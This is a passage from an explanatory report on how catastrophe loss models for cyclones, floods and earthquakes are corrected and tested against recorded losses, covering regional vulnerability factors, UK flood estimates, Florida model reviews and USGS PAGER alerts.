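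| Correction | Corrected predictions | Total damage ratio | Root-mean-squared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 100, 1,000 | 1.76 | 2.12 |
| Multiply by 0.57 | 5.7, 57, 568 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| Multiply by 1.14 | 11, 114, 1,145 | 2.02 | 2.09 |

Each correction makes the model worse by the other criterion. An insurer who pays for all three events cares about the total, while an official who must respond to each event separately cares more about the typical error. The model's actual fault is that it predicts too little damage in the small event and too much in the large one, and neither multiplier corrects this.

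The same conflict appeared when Eberenz and colleagues fitted a single function to all 473 events. Minimising the typical error gave a V½ of 73.4 m/s, which raises predicted losses slightly. Matching the total gave 110.1 m/s, which divides the predicted damage by 4.7 at 50 m/s and by 3.4 at 70 m/s. It also increased the root-mean-squared fraction from 22 to 33. For European windstorms, Mishra and colleagues compared the ordinary root mean square error, which large losses dominate, with a logarithmic version, and report that the choice of criterion changes the results there too.

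### Nine regions

Eberenz and colleagues then fitted a separate function to each of nine regions. The "typical error" in the table is the root-mean-squared fraction, given first for the US function and then for the function that minimises it.

| Region | Events | Total damage ratio, US function | V½ fitted to typical error (m/s) | V½ fitted to total (m/s) | Typical error, US function | Typical error, fitted |
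|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean, Central America, Mexico | 73 | 0.68 | 59.6 | 66.3 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| United States and Canada | 43 | 2.11 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| North Indian Ocean | 31 | 0.85 | 58.7 | 70.8 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Oceania with Australia | 48 | 0.60 | 49.7 | 64.1 | 22.5 | 14.7 |
| Madagascar and Mozambique | 19 | 0.20 | 46.8 | 52.4 | 20.1 | 8.6 |
| South East Asia | 43 | 0.62 | 56.7 | 66.4 | 15.2 | 11.3 |
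| Philippines | 83 | 25.9 | 84.7 | 188.4 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Mainland China | 69 | 5.3 | 80.2 | 112.8 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao | 64 | 35.6 | 135.6 | 190.5 | 73.8 | 35.9 |

The US function predicted 36 times the reported damage in Japan and its neighbours, but only a fifth of the reported damage in Madagascar and Mozambique. A worldwide multiplier chosen to match the global total would therefore have made the predictions for Madagascar and Mozambique worse. This is good evidence for regional factors, although the researchers divided the western Pacific countries partly by whether the US function typically predicted too much damage there. That division guarantees some contrast between the groups, but it is unlikely to explain one this large.

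The US function also predicted twice the reported damage in the United States and Canada. Since the function is based on American buildings, the error may come from the simulated winds, the asset values or the damage reports. A regional factor therefore corrects for errors in the whole model for that region, not only for the strength of its buildings.

The two fitted values of V½ are more trustworthy where they are closer together. They differ by only 3 m/s in the United States and Canada, but by 104 m/s in the Philippines. The modelled average annual loss in the Philippines is 0.8 billion or 14 billion dollars, depending on the fitting criterion, while reported losses are 1.1 billion a year. The modelled worldwide loss ranges from 51 to 121 billion dollars a year.

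In every region, the function fitted to the total predicts lower losses than the one fitted to the typical error, which suggests that much of the scatter comes from the predictions, some of which are far too high. If the model gave the correct median loss for each storm and actual losses varied widely around it, the actual total would exceed the predicted total, because a few unexpectedly large losses would add more than the small ones took away. But the functions fitted to the typical error predicted totals between 1.2 and 16 times the reported ones.

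### The errors that remain

Across all 473 events, the regional functions fitted to the typical error reduced that error only from a factor of 22 to a factor of 17, and those fitted to total damage increased it to a factor of 24. Eberenz and colleagues therefore recommend the functions fitted to total damage for estimating average losses in a region, and warn that the model is unsuitable for single storms.

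So much scatter also makes the correction factors uncertain. Even if the events are independent, the 95% interval for the average error extends by a factor of 2.6 in either direction for the 19 events in Madagascar and Mozambique, and by a factor of 2.2 for the 83 in the Philippines.

Two storms in the Philippines show why a single correction factor can't fix the model. With the function fitted to the typical error, the model predicted 100 billion dollars of damage from Typhoon Xangsane in 2006, but reported damage was 263 million. For Tropical Storm Ketsana in 2009, it predicted 1 million dollars, but reported damage was 401 million. Ketsana's winds were weak, and most of its damage came from floods and landslides, which the model does not simulate. A factor that lowered all the predictions would improve the one for Xangsane but make the one for Ketsana worse.

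The large overpredictions were concentrated in storms that hit Manila. The model predicted more than ten times the reported damage for 16 of the 19 storms that affected the city directly, but for only 9 of the other 64.

### Errors that cancel

Eberenz and colleagues suggest that all three components of the model may contribute to the overprediction in Manila. Most storms cross the island of Luzon from the east before reaching the city, but the wind model does not account for terrain, so the simulated winds may be too strong. The exposure data place much of the country's wealth in cities and leave out farms. The model also uses the same vulnerability function for city and countryside, although Manila's buildings may be sturdier than rural ones.

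Raising V½ lowers the predicted losses whichever of these is the cause. The value fitted to the Philippine total, 188 m/s, is more than twice the peak sustained wind in Typhoon Haiyan, one of the strongest storms on record. In US engineering data, V½ for buildings is between 52 and 89 m/s. The researchers had allowed values outside this range partly because the function also had to account for surge and rain. But those hazards add damage, so they should have lowered V½. A value of 188 m/s can't realistically describe Philippine houses, and is a sign that the function is compensating for errors elsewhere.

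Errors can also cancel within a single event. For Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, the model fitted to the typical error predicted 1.8 billion dollars of damage against a reported 10.5 billion, which is close by this model's standards. However, it probably overestimated wind damage in the cities of Iloilo and Cebu and left out the storm surge that devastated Tacloban.

A calculation shows why it matters which component is wrong. Suppose the US function is correct, and a model predicts twice the true loss wherever the true wind is 50 m/s. The asset values might be double the true values, the simulated winds might be 15% too strong (enough to double the damage at that speed), or the modeller might have set V½ at 63 m/s instead of 74.7 m/s. Halving every prediction corrects the predicted loss at 50 m/s in all three cases. The table shows the corrected prediction as a multiple of the true loss.

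| True wind | Asset values doubled | Winds 15% too strong | V½ too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m/s | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 m/s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70 m/s | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A modeller whose data come mostly from storms of about 50 m/s could not tell from total losses whether the asset values, the winds or the buildings were wrong. The factor of one half works at every wind speed if the asset values were wrong, but it underestimates the damage from the most violent storms by about 30% if the error was in the winds or the buildings.

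Commercial modellers face the same difficulty. Khanduri, a senior vice president at Tokio Marine Technologies, writes that modellers "tweak" their parameters to match the insurance industry's losses from past events. According to Déroche, an organisation called PERILS collects claims from insurers after large disasters, which helps to establish vulnerability curves for the whole market. Such curves incorporate any errors in the modeller's winds and asset values.

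### Why modellers correct anyway

A model whose errors cancel out can still predict better than one without a correction. In *Vulnerability in a Tropical Cyclone Risk Model*, Baldwin, Lee and colleagues (2023) built another risk model for the Philippines using the same form of vulnerability function. They expect their simulated winds to be too strong because the simulation ignores the roughness of the land, which slows real winds. They consider this acceptable, particularly because they fitted the vulnerability functions to those same winds.

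This is a reasonable defence, but their model, like the town model with stronger houses, will give wrong results if someone corrects the hazard without refitting the vulnerability functions. Eberenz and colleagues similarly warn that their own functions implicitly include damage from surge and rain, so a model that simulates those hazards separately needs a flatter function for wind.

Bertogg, Karaca and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re argue in *From Scientific Findings to an Insurance Loss Model* (2008) that comparisons with past losses improve a loss model's components. In their account, a loss model tests its components for shaking, soil and buildings together, along with the links between them. For example, a ground-motion model might express shaking in a form that the building model can't use properly, and specialists working on only one of the two could miss this. When small and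 medium earthquakes cause less damage than predicted, modellers start to question both the hazard and vulnerability components.

The argument is convincing if the mismatch leads to an investigation, but much less so if the modeller just changes the easiest parameter to change. Bertogg and colleagues also defend applying loss experience from countries with many earthquakes to countries with few. Insurers often have no alternative, but the cyclone results show how badly a function can fail when modellers apply it in another country without checking it.

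### Testing a factor on new events

A correction factor should improve predictions for events that were not used to choose it. Eberenz and colleagues judged their functions by comparing the two fits and the scatter among the same 473 events. They chose V½ to make the total damage ratio equal 1, so that ratio is not evidence of accuracy.

In the three-event example, a modeller who had seen only the first two events would have compared predicted losses of 110 with actual losses of 130 and raised all predictions by 18%. This would have moved the prediction for the third and largest event from 1,000 to 1,182, further from the actual loss of 500.

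Mishra and colleagues used insured losses from 12 European countries between 1999 and 2024. They left out one event at a time, fitted the multiplier to the rest and predicted the missing loss. These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the model fitted to all the events, and the researchers concluded that the multiplier was robust and suitable for predicting future events. The correlation shows that no single storm determines the multiplier. But removing one event from a long list rarely changes a single multiplier by much, so the two sets of predictions would be similar even if both were far from the recorded losses. The better test is the error between each prediction and the recorded loss for the event left out, which the researchers also calculated.

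Testing correction factors on withheld events can't reveal a bias that all the events share. The PERILS database that Mishra and colleagues used includes a windstorm only if insured losses pass a threshold, originally 200 million euros and higher since 2022. It is therefore more likely to include a storm that did more damage than expected than one that did less, so even an unbiased model would seem to predict too little damage on average. The researchers found that the original vulnerability function underestimated losses across Europe, and this selection may account for part of the shortfall. Their factors also reflect differences in insurance, because the model covers all assets and the database covers only insured losses.

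Khanduri recommends testing models on the losses of individual insurance companies, since modellers have often already used the industry's total for fitting. Each company has its own mix of regions and types of business, so errors that cancel out in the total may show up in a single company's losses. For example, a model that predicts too much damage to homes and too little to offices might look accurate only for an insurer with the average mix.

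### Evidence about the components

Independent data on one component of a model can show whether a correction has a physical basis. Baldwin and colleagues first used one function for the whole Philippines, fitted to the typical error, which predicted 9.3 times the total reported damage. They then fitted V½ separately for each region that storms had damaged. Most values were between 60 and 120 m/s, but Manila's was 180 m/s.

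The researchers checked these values against a government survey of household roofs. V½ tended to be higher in regions where strong materials such as iron and concrete were common relative to thatch. The researchers fitted a straight line to this relationship and used it to set the final value for every region, including one with no recorded landfalls. The ratio of total predicted damage to total reported damage fell from 9.3 to 2.0, although they had not fitted the model to the reported total.

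The roof survey makes the regional differences more believable because it is independent of the damage reports, but it doesn't show that Manila's buildings are as strong as the fitted value implies. Manila has both the strongest roofs and the highest V½, so it has a large influence on the line, and its simulated winds are probably too strong. The typical error fell only slightly, from a factor of 92 to 81. Many destructive storms still had a predicted loss of zero, which changing V½ cannot correct.

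Wind measurements would be more direct evidence. If instruments in Manila showed that the simulated winds were too strong, the modeller could correct the winds and fit the vulnerability function again. The fitted V½ should then fall towards the range that engineers expect. If it stayed near 180 m/s, the modeller would check the exposure data next.

### Regions with few events

A region with three recorded storms can't support its own factor, but ignoring those storms wastes information. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the modeller moves each region's estimate towards the average for all regions, and moves it further when the region has fewer events. On a logarithmic scale:

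Pooled estimate = w × (region's own average) + (1 − w) × (average of all regions)

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of events in the region, σ is how much single events scatter within a region, and τ is how much the true factors differ between regions. If events scatter widely and regions are similar, a region's own record gets little weight.

Suppose σ is 2, τ is 1 and the average region needs no correction. In one region, reported losses average five times the predictions. With three events, w is 0.43 and the pooled factor is 2.0. With 19 events the factor is 3.8, and with 83 it is 4.6. The method protects regions with few events from extreme factors that arise by chance, but it corrects too little when such a region really is unusual.

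Eberenz and colleagues used a cruder rule. They merged countries into regions, aiming for at least 30 events in each, so a country with 43 events gets its own function and one with ten uses its group's. Baldwin and colleagues came closer to partial pooling by moving regions towards a line based on roofs instead of towards a common average. But they moved every region all the way to the line, even those with many storms.

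### Higher prices after large disasters

The same damage often costs more to repair after a large disaster than after a small one, an effect called demand surge. *Demand Surge Following Earthquakes* (Olsen, 2012) cites reported increases of 20% to 50%, including 35% after the 1989 earthquake in Newcastle, Australia, and 20% after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. Commercial models usually multiply the loss at each property by a factor between 1.0 and 1.6 before they apply deductibles. Because the deductible stays the same, the insurer's payment rises by a larger percentage than the repair cost.

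Labour seems to matter more than materials. After the 1886 earthquake in Charleston, South Carolina, union bricklayers demanded 67% more than before. After Northridge, building material prices in Los Angeles did not rise, but contractors were scarce. An engineer who was there told Olsen that some contractors may have doubled their bids.

Demand surge is difficult to measure because prices also change for other reasons. *On the contribution of reconstruction labor wages and material prices* (Olsen and Porter, 2011) compares repair costs before and after nine hurricane seasons in 52 cities on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States. Even without a tropical storm, costs changed by up to 20% in either direction within six months. Wind speed, the number of storms and earlier price changes explained about half the variation. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between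 regions and years, so data from more cities hit by the same hurricane would do little to reduce it. The summary of *What We Know about Demand Surge* (Olsen and Porter, 2011) notes that the effect has no standard definition or generally accepted predictive theory.

An allowance for demand surge still has a better justification than a factor that only closes a gap, because people have observed the mechanism. But it can be counted twice, because, as Déroche points out, past claims already include the higher prices. Suppose a modeller fits a factor to claims from large disasters in which prices rose by 25%, then adds a separate 25% allowance. The model now includes a 56% increase. Without the separate allowance, the fitted factor would be right for large disasters but would overestimate losses from small ones by 25%. If the size of the price increase is known, the modeller should remove it from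 the claims before fitting the factor.

### Why the largest losses need separate treatment

Most events in any record are ordinary, and a factor that suits them may not suit the extremes. For example, if a model predicts only a fifth of the reported damage, multiplying its output by five can give impossible losses. At a wind speed of 70 m/s, the US function already predicts a 42% loss, which would become 210%. Lowering V½ instead avoids this problem because the function can never exceed 100%.

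Large storms also cause damage in ways other than wind. The function with a V½ of 188 m/s matches the total for the Philippines by greatly reducing the predicted wind damage everywhere. Applied to Haiyan, it would cut the earlier prediction of 1.8 billion dollars to between 90 and 180 million, but the reported damage was 10.5 billion. A model with the right total for 83 storms would thus underestimate the worst of them by a factor of about 60 or more.

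Bertogg and colleagues report that modelled earthquake risk in insurance gradually fell, with some exceptions, as modellers fitted their models to observed damage. Most of the available data come from small and medium earthquakes. The lower estimates are also an improvement for large earthquakes if the models had overestimated damage at every level of shaking. But if they had overestimated it only for weak shaking, the same correction could leave insurers with too little capital for a large earthquake. The researchers say that even for California, data on large earthquakes are too scarce to remove this uncertainty.

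Correcting the size of losses also doesn't change how often the model produces extreme events. Baldwin and colleagues generated artificial storms with a separate program and adjusted the number of storms so that each region's landfall rate matched the historical record. In the adjusted set, winds like Haiyan's had a return period of several thousand years in Eastern Visayas, the region Haiyan struck, although they had occurred once in a 76-year record. One such storm doesn't prove the model wrong. If the return period is 3,000 years in each of 16 independent regions, the chance of at least one such storm in 76 years is about one in three. But the adjustment didn't test how many landfalls should be as strong as Haiyan.

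## Comparing modelled annual losses with decades of claims

Correction factors fitted to individual disasters change the size of predicted losses but not their frequency. Annual claims can test both, because they include quiet years as well as bad ones. Analysts first have to adjust old claims, because prices were lower, there were fewer buildings, and only people with insurance made claims. They then average the claims and compare the result with the model's average annual loss.

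### Adjusting old claims

The usual method multiplies and divides each year's claims by a series of factors:

Adjusted loss = claims × growth in prices × growth in exposure ÷ share of all losses that the claims cover

Suppose a flood in 2000 led to £100 million of claims. If prices have since risen by 60% and there is 25% more property at risk, the same flood would now lead to £200 million of claims. If the claims cover only half of all losses, the adjusted loss is £400 million.

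Analysts rarely know how much property stood on the floodplain each year, so they often use gross domestic product (GDP) as a substitute. GDP in current prices already includes inflation, so combining it with a price index would count inflation twice. The formula also does not account for new flood defences, so if a town has built a flood wall since 2000, the adjusted loss overstates its present risk.

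To compare claims with an exceedance probability curve, analysts rank the adjusted yearly totals and assign each a return period. In a twenty-year record, the largest total gets a return period of about 21 years and the second largest about half that. The return periods at the top of the ranking are very uncertain. The 90% range for the true return period of the worst year in twenty is about 7 to 390 years.

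### What the UK studies compared

The Association of British Insurers has published its members' payments for flooded homes since 1998. The Environment Agency, which oversees flood risk in England, uses a national model to estimate average annual flood damage. Penning-Rowsell (2021), in *Comparing the scale of modelled and recorded current flood risk*, found that the modelled damage was between 2.06 and more than 9 times the comparable insured losses for 1998 to 2018, depending on the assumptions. Penning-Rowsell considered several explanations for the difference, found many implausible and did not resolve the question.

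In *A climate-conditioned catastrophe risk model for UK flooding* (2023), Bates, Savage and colleagues compared the official loss figure and the insurance claims with their own new model. The official figure covers homes and businesses in England, but only for flooding from rivers and the sea, and it values damaged goods at their second-hand price, without tax. The claims cover all types of flooding across the UK, but only in homes, and insurers pay for new replacements.

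The researchers converted both to the full financial cost for homes and businesses in Great Britain in 2020. The table shows the factors they list in *Supplementary information*. The last adjustment is the factor needed to reach their published totals.

| Adjustment | Insurers' claims | Official estimate (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | £0.19 billion | £0.664 billion |
| Convert to Great Britain | × 0.98 | × 1.24 |
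| People who had no insurance or did not claim | × 1.17 | – |
| Insurers outside the association | × 1.25 | – |
| Businesses | × 1.79 | – |
| New replacements for old goods | – | × 1.6 |
| Surface water flooding | – | × 1.25 |
| Prices and economic growth (and sales tax, for the official estimate) | × 1.46 | × 1.36 |
| Adjusted figure | £0.714 billion | £2.246 billion |

Both figures more than tripled, so the ratio between them changed only from 3.5 to 3.1. But an analyst who applied only some of the factors could get a very different ratio. Reducing the claims to England's share, to second-hand values and to flooding from rivers and the sea raises the ratio to 8.8. Then adding losses for uninsured people, other insurers and businesses lowers it to 3.4. Bates and colleagues took most of these factors from Penning-Rowsell, whose wide range probably arose in a similar way.

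The official estimate had already fallen a long way since 2008, when the national model, which then covered England and Wales, estimated annual losses at more than £5 billion because it greatly overestimated flood depths. According to Bates and colleagues, the Agency replaced the depth-based damage calculation with an average loss per property, capped water levels at the top of the flood defences, and set the damage from floods more frequent than once in 30 years to zero. Its staff also changed local results that looked implausible.

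Frequent floods have a large effect on average annual loss. A model that wrongly predicts £1 billion of damage in a 5-year flood adds £200 million to the average, while the same error in a 200-year flood adds only £5 million. Removing the frequent floods from the model lowers its average annual loss but doesn't correct the water depths in the remaining floods.

### Is a 2% match strong evidence?

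The new model simulates 10,000 years of floods and gives an average annual loss of £730 million, 2% more than the adjusted claims. To see how much a short record can vary by chance, Bates and colleagues drew 10,000 random 20-year periods from the simulation. The middle 90% of the 20-year averages ran from £430 million to £1.14 billion. Even if the model were perfect, the average of a 20-year record would fall within 2% of the model's average only about one time in 17, so the closeness of the match is mostly luck.

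The record still helps rule out large errors. Suppose 20-year averages follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that the researchers found. The observed £714 million is then only 2.3 times as probable under their model as it would be if the true average were 50% higher, but 13 times as probable as if it were twice as high, and several hundred times as probable as if it were three times as high. The claims are therefore strong evidence against the official figure of £2.2 billion, but they only weakly favour £730 million over £1 billion.

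The adjustments add uncertainty. If four of the factors applied to the claims each have an independent error of 10%, the adjusted total has an error of about 20%. The factor for businesses comes from only three periods of flooding. If it were 2.0 instead of 1.79, the adjusted claims would be £798 million and the model's estimate would be 9% too low.

The total also can't show whether the model divides the damage correctly between rivers (£382 million), the sea (£198 million) and surface water (£150 million). Bates and colleagues therefore tested the hazard separately by comparing their predicted water levels for the 2005 flood in Carlisle with 263 marks the flood left around the city. The root mean square error was 0.41 m, compared with 0.36 m for a detailed local model fitted to the site. This makes it less likely that the total is right only because large errors cancelled, although Carlisle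 is one city and its flood came from rivers.

### Could missing rare floods explain the gap?

The official estimate could be higher because it includes floods so rare that twenty years of claims may not include any. Bates and colleagues reject this explanation because £2.2 billion lies far outside their simulated 20-year averages. However, those averages come from their model, and if it underestimates rare floods, it also underestimates how much a 20-year average can vary.

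The gap between the modelled annual loss and the claims record is about £1.5 billion a year. If floods that happen once a century on average caused all of it, each would have to cost about £150 billion, but the new model puts the 100-year annual loss at £5.2 billion. If floods that happen once in 20 years caused it, each would have to cost about £30 billion. *Disastrous flooding in July 2021 in Germany* (Merz, Apel and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar figure, 30 billion euros, for a flood it calls unprecedented. People in Britain would have noticed floods that large every 20 years, so they don't explain the gap.

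The UK's climate change risk assessment uses a separate program, the Future Flood Explorer, which takes official hazard data as its input. For the floods of summer 2007, an earlier version also predicted too many flooded properties, 2.2 times the number in the best reconstruction of the event. The absence of rare floods from the claims record can't explain this overestimate, because the comparison is with a flood that happened.

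Sayers and Partners' *Comparing the Future Flood Explorer to present day risks* (2020) reports that the program's estimate of average annual damage for England was within 10% of the official figure. This is a useful check that the program reproduces its inputs, but it isn't independent evidence that either figure is right.

### England's new assessment

The Environment Agency has since rebuilt its model. *National assessment of flood and coastal erosion risk in England 2024* describes maps with a resolution of 2 m instead of 50 m, about 1,000 local flood models and new estimates of water depth. The number of properties in areas at high risk of flooding from rivers and the sea (a chance above 1 in 30 each year) rose by 88% to 367,900, and the number for surface water tripled to about 1.07 million. The Agency attributes the surface water increase almost entirely to better data and methods,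 not to a real change in risk.

The Environment Agency's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* (2026) followed with loss estimates of £1.1 billion a year for rivers and the sea and £1.2 billion a year for surface water. The Agency went back to calculating damage from water depth. It now leaves out only floods with an annual probability of 1 in 3 or more, because including them would make the national results unrealistic.

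The gap between the official estimate and the claims appears to have grown. Converting the adjusted claims back to economic damage in England, with the same factors and a 20% sales tax, gives about £300 million a year at 2020 prices. The new official total of £2.3 billion is about six times higher, even after raising the claims-based figure by 30% for inflation. Indirect costs, which the Agency also estimated, may explain part of the gap. The disagreement is greatest for surface water, where the model from Bates and colleagues, converted in the same way, gives only about £60 million.

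The Environment Agency argues that claims are hard to compare with its estimates because flood records are incomplete and lack the rarest floods. That is a good reason not to expect a close match, but it doesn't apply to frequent floods. If 1.44 million properties are in high-risk areas, counting those at risk from both sources twice, floodwater should reach the land around at least 48,000 properties in an average year. The floods of summer 2007, among the worst in recent decades, flooded around 55,000 homes. The Agency counted about 5,000 flooded properties in the storms of winter 2023 to 2024.

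Floor heights may explain much of this difference. The Agency measures depth from the ground outside, and floors are often about 20 cm higher. Of the properties at high risk from surface water, 83% are in areas where the water would probably be less than 30 cm deep. A small error in floor height could therefore change whether the model predicts damage to the ground floor or only water in the garden. Surveying floor heights and counting the homes that flood each year would test this without waiting for a rare flood.

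National policy uses even larger figures. The Climate Change Committee's 2026 estimate puts current UK flood damage at £3.3 billion a year, according to Insurance Business' *UK insurers face mounting climate exposure, CCC report says*. For the same assessment, the committee had Sayers and Partners update the Future Flood Explorer with the latest hazard data. Insurers paid £312 million for flooded homes in 2025, according to Insurance Times. Scaling this up with the earlier factors to include uninsured people, other insurers and businesses gives about £820 million. One year is weak evidence, but the claims still give no sign of losses on the scale of the official estimates.

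### Five German floods

A long simulation used to estimate average annual losses can also be tested against individual floods. Germany's Regional Flood Model simulates 5,000 years of weather, river flow, flooding and damage in the country's major river basins. Its developers compared it with reported losses from five floods between 1990 and 2003. The reported losses were within the model's uncertainty range for every flood except the one in 2002, which involved the dike breaches mentioned earlier.

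The model simulates water flowing over dikes but not through breaches. Many dikes failed while the water was below the height they were designed to withstand, because water seeped underneath or their slopes gave way. Raising the simulated river levels would therefore have been the wrong correction. Multiplying all the losses by a factor large enough to match the 2002 losses would have made the model less accurate for ordinary floods.

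The one case in five that the model got wrong was an extreme flood, the kind that can dominate an average over a few decades. The developers estimate an average annual loss of 529 million euros, with a range of 245 to 940 million. They point out that this agrees with other models, but models can agree because they all leave out the same kind of failure. The developers also cite an estimate from reported losses of 740 million to 2.5 billion euros, which overlaps only with the top of their range.

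The July 2021 flood cost more than three times the model's 200-year loss of 8.9 billion euros, and about twice the upper end of the range for that loss. The comparison isn't exact, because the model covers only homes, businesses and farms. But one such flood adds a billion euros a year to a 30-year average, so whether a model's estimate seems too high or too low can depend on the start and end dates.

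### What Florida and Lloyd's ask for

In Florida, the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology reviews the science, engineering, actuarial methods and software of hurricane models. Modellers have to report the average annual loss to homes from their simulated storms and from the storms of the past century or so. Lloyd's' *External catastrophe Model validation* (2012) reproduces the results that five models submitted under the commission's 2009 standards:

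| Model | Ratio of simulated to past | Simulated storms (billion dollars a year) | Past storms (billion dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, version 10 | 1.16 | 3.26 | 2.80 |
| EQE | 1.22 | 3.99 | 3.26 |
| AIR | 1.27 | 3.62 | 2.84 |
| ARA | 1.28 | 5.28 | 4.13 |
| RMS, version 11 | 1.30 | 3.47 | 2.67 |

Modellers calculate the losses for past storms by running historical hurricanes through their own models, not by adding up claims, which is why the highest figure is 55% above the lowest. The ratio therefore tests whether the simulated storms are more frequent or more severe than the real ones. It can't test the damage calculation, because doubling the damage from every storm would leave the ratio unchanged.

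All five ratios are above 1. RMS, a catastrophe modelling company, explains that 110 years is too short to capture the full range of possible hurricanes. This is reasonable, because a few enormous losses raise the long-run average and most records of that length contain too few of them. But a model with too many severe storms would produce the same pattern. The five ratios are also not independent evidence, since all the modellers used much the same history.

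In an illustrative calculation in the Lloyd's document, past losses were 73% of the modelled average. Leaving out simulated events rarer than once in 111 years raised this to 83%, which suggests that rare storms explain only part of the gap. The rest could be chance or a fault in the model.

The commission's approval also excluded storm surge and RMS's "medium-term" rates, both of which insurers used. These optional rates forecast hurricane activity over the next five years, and the commission had not reviewed them. In version 11, the forecast number of major hurricanes reaching the US coast was 39% higher than the long-term average.

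Lloyd's, the London insurance market, offers a worked example rather than a checklist for companies that use a bought model under the Solvency II rules. It makes the insurer responsible for deciding whether the model represents the risk to its own portfolio, and the more that risk matters to the company, the more work the insurer should do. The insurer's staff should keep the vendor's statements separate from their own opinions, compare the model with industry losses and the company's own experience, and record any adjustments and limitations before a senior person or committee signs off.

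The example includes a test against insured losses from past hurricanes. One source is PCS, a service that surveys insurers and officials after a disaster and then refines its estimate with a model of the buildings in the area, so its "observed" losses are partly modelled. Lloyd's notes that the assumed frequency of storms does not affect the modelled loss from a particular storm but does affect the exceedance probability curve. An insurer's model could therefore reproduce the losses from every past hurricane and still give the wrong 100-year loss.

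### Three models of one Chilean portfolio

*Hazard validation of vendor catastrophe models with application to reinsurance* (Styles, 2016) describes three commercial earthquake models that a reinsurer ran for the same insurer in Chile. Their estimates of the 250-year loss, before deductibles and limits, differed by up to 60%, or 2.5 billion dollars. The underwriter wanted to know which model to use for pricing, or whether to blend them.

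After a large earthquake, claims can show whether a model predicts too much or too little damage for the shaking that occurred, but not how often such shaking occurs in Santiago. A few decades without a rare loss hardly distinguish a return period of 250 years from one of 100.

Styles instead proposed starting with the hazard. The reinsurer could compare how often each model produces earthquakes of different magnitudes, both across Chile and around Santiago, where the company had most of its exposure. It could also fit a statistical distribution to the historical earthquakes and check whether the models fall within its 90% confidence limits. But the historical record is only one of many that could have occurred, so more than one model could pass.

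Even the models' shaking maps were hard to compare, because one allowed for soft soil, another assumed bare rock, and the reinsurer didn't know which the third did. Blending the three models' loss estimates would give the underwriter a single figure, but no one could use claims records to show that it was closer to the true 250-year loss than any of the individual estimates.

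## Loss forecasts issued while a disaster was unfolding

Forecasters who publish a loss estimate in the first hours after an earthquake or a hurricane's landfall cannot have adjusted it to match the damage, because nobody yet knows how much there is. These estimates are therefore the closest thing disaster modelling has to a true forecast test. The teams in the Lodi blind test also worked without seeing the damage, but the organisers gave them the water depths. Live forecasters must also estimate the hazard from a few instruments and early reports, and their first estimate of it is often wrong.

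### How a live estimate differs from a long-term model

Commercial firms often produce live estimates by reusing their long-term models. Fulcher and colleagues describe how this works for hurricanes. About 24 hours before landfall, the firm tells insurers which simulated storms in the model's catalogue most resemble the real one, and the insurers look up what those storms would cost them. A few days after landfall, the firm issues a map of wind speeds that insurers can run through the model. Even a large catalogue rarely contains a close match for a real storm, so insurers' first estimates often differ a lot from their eventual losses.

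Torres (2017), in *Reduction of Uncertainty in Post-Event Seismic Loss Estimates Using Observation Data*, turns the matching into a formula. Each simulated earthquake i has a loss Lᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1:

Estimated loss = Σ wᵢLᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to (frequency of i) × (how closely i resembles the real earthquake)

The imaginary town's catalogue has 100 earthquakes of 0.1 g, 20 of 0.2 g and five of 0.4 g, with losses per earthquake of 2, 15 and 41 million euros respectively. If an earthquake strikes and nothing else is known, the estimated loss is the catalogue average of 5.6 million euros. If early reports fit 0.2 g and 0.4 g equally well, and 0.1 g only a tenth as well, the estimate rises to 15 million euros.

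With ten earthquakes of 0.4 g in the catalogue instead of five, the live estimate would have been 18 million, and nobody could tell from one earthquake which estimate was better. Yet the five extra earthquakes would cut the return period of a 41 million loss from 2,000 years to 1,000. A live forecast therefore tests the damage calculation and the first hazard data together but, like a reconstruction, does not test how often disasters occur.

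Torres applied the method to Chilean earthquakes of 1997 and 2010. The estimates tended to settle as data arrived, but a stable estimate could still be wrong.

### From a shaking map to an alert

The best public source of live forecasts is PAGER (Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response), a system run by the US Geological Survey, or USGS. It has issued loss forecasts for earthquakes around the world since September 2010, usually within half an hour. USGS's *PAGER* (2010) sets out the steps:

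1. Seismologists determine the earthquake's magnitude, location and depth.
2. ShakeMap, the system used in the Greek reconstructions, estimates the shaking at each place, with a soil map inferred from the slope of the land. It adds the size and direction of the fault rupture once these are known.
3. PAGER lays the shaking over a population map and counts the people exposed to each intensity.
4. It multiplies each count by a fatality rate and adds up the results.

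The fatality rates come from Jaiswal and Wald (2010), in *An empirical model for global earthquake fatality estimation*. They follow the same kind of curve as the fragility curves of engineers, with S for the shaking intensity:

Deaths = Σ (people exposed to intensity S) × Φ(ln(S/θ)/β)

Jaiswal and Wald chose θ and β for each country, or group of similar countries, to match the death tolls of earthquakes from 1973 to 2007 as closely as possible. A similar model predicts economic losses.

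PAGER publishes the probability that deaths and economic losses fall in each of several bands, most of which span a factor of ten. It also assigns a colour to the median estimate of each. Yellow starts at one death or 1 million dollars in losses, orange at 100 deaths or 100 million dollars, and red at 1,000 deaths or 1 billion dollars. The more severe of the two colours becomes the overall alert. Green and yellow alerts go out automatically, but a seismologist may hold an orange or red one for up to about 20 minutes until the estimates of the earthquake's magnitude and location stabilise.

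### How often PAGER gets the level right

By December 2025, PAGER had produced 10,513 alerts, of which 10,063 were green, 333 yellow, 72 orange and 45 red. *PAGER 2.0* (Jaiswal, Wald and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system is 95% accurate, mainly in separating harmless earthquakes from consequential ones.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most earthquakes are harmless. In *Impact-Based Earthquake Alerts with the U.S. Geological Survey's PAGER System*, Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues (2012) analysed 746 earthquakes from PAGER's first ten months, and only 25 had known deaths or economic losses. A system that always issued a green alert would have been right about 97% of the time. Green alerts are still useful, since relief agencies can learn from them that a large earthquake in an empty region needs no response, but PAGER's skill has to be judged on the damaging earthquakes.

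Wald and colleagues scored 16 alerts of yellow or higher from those months:

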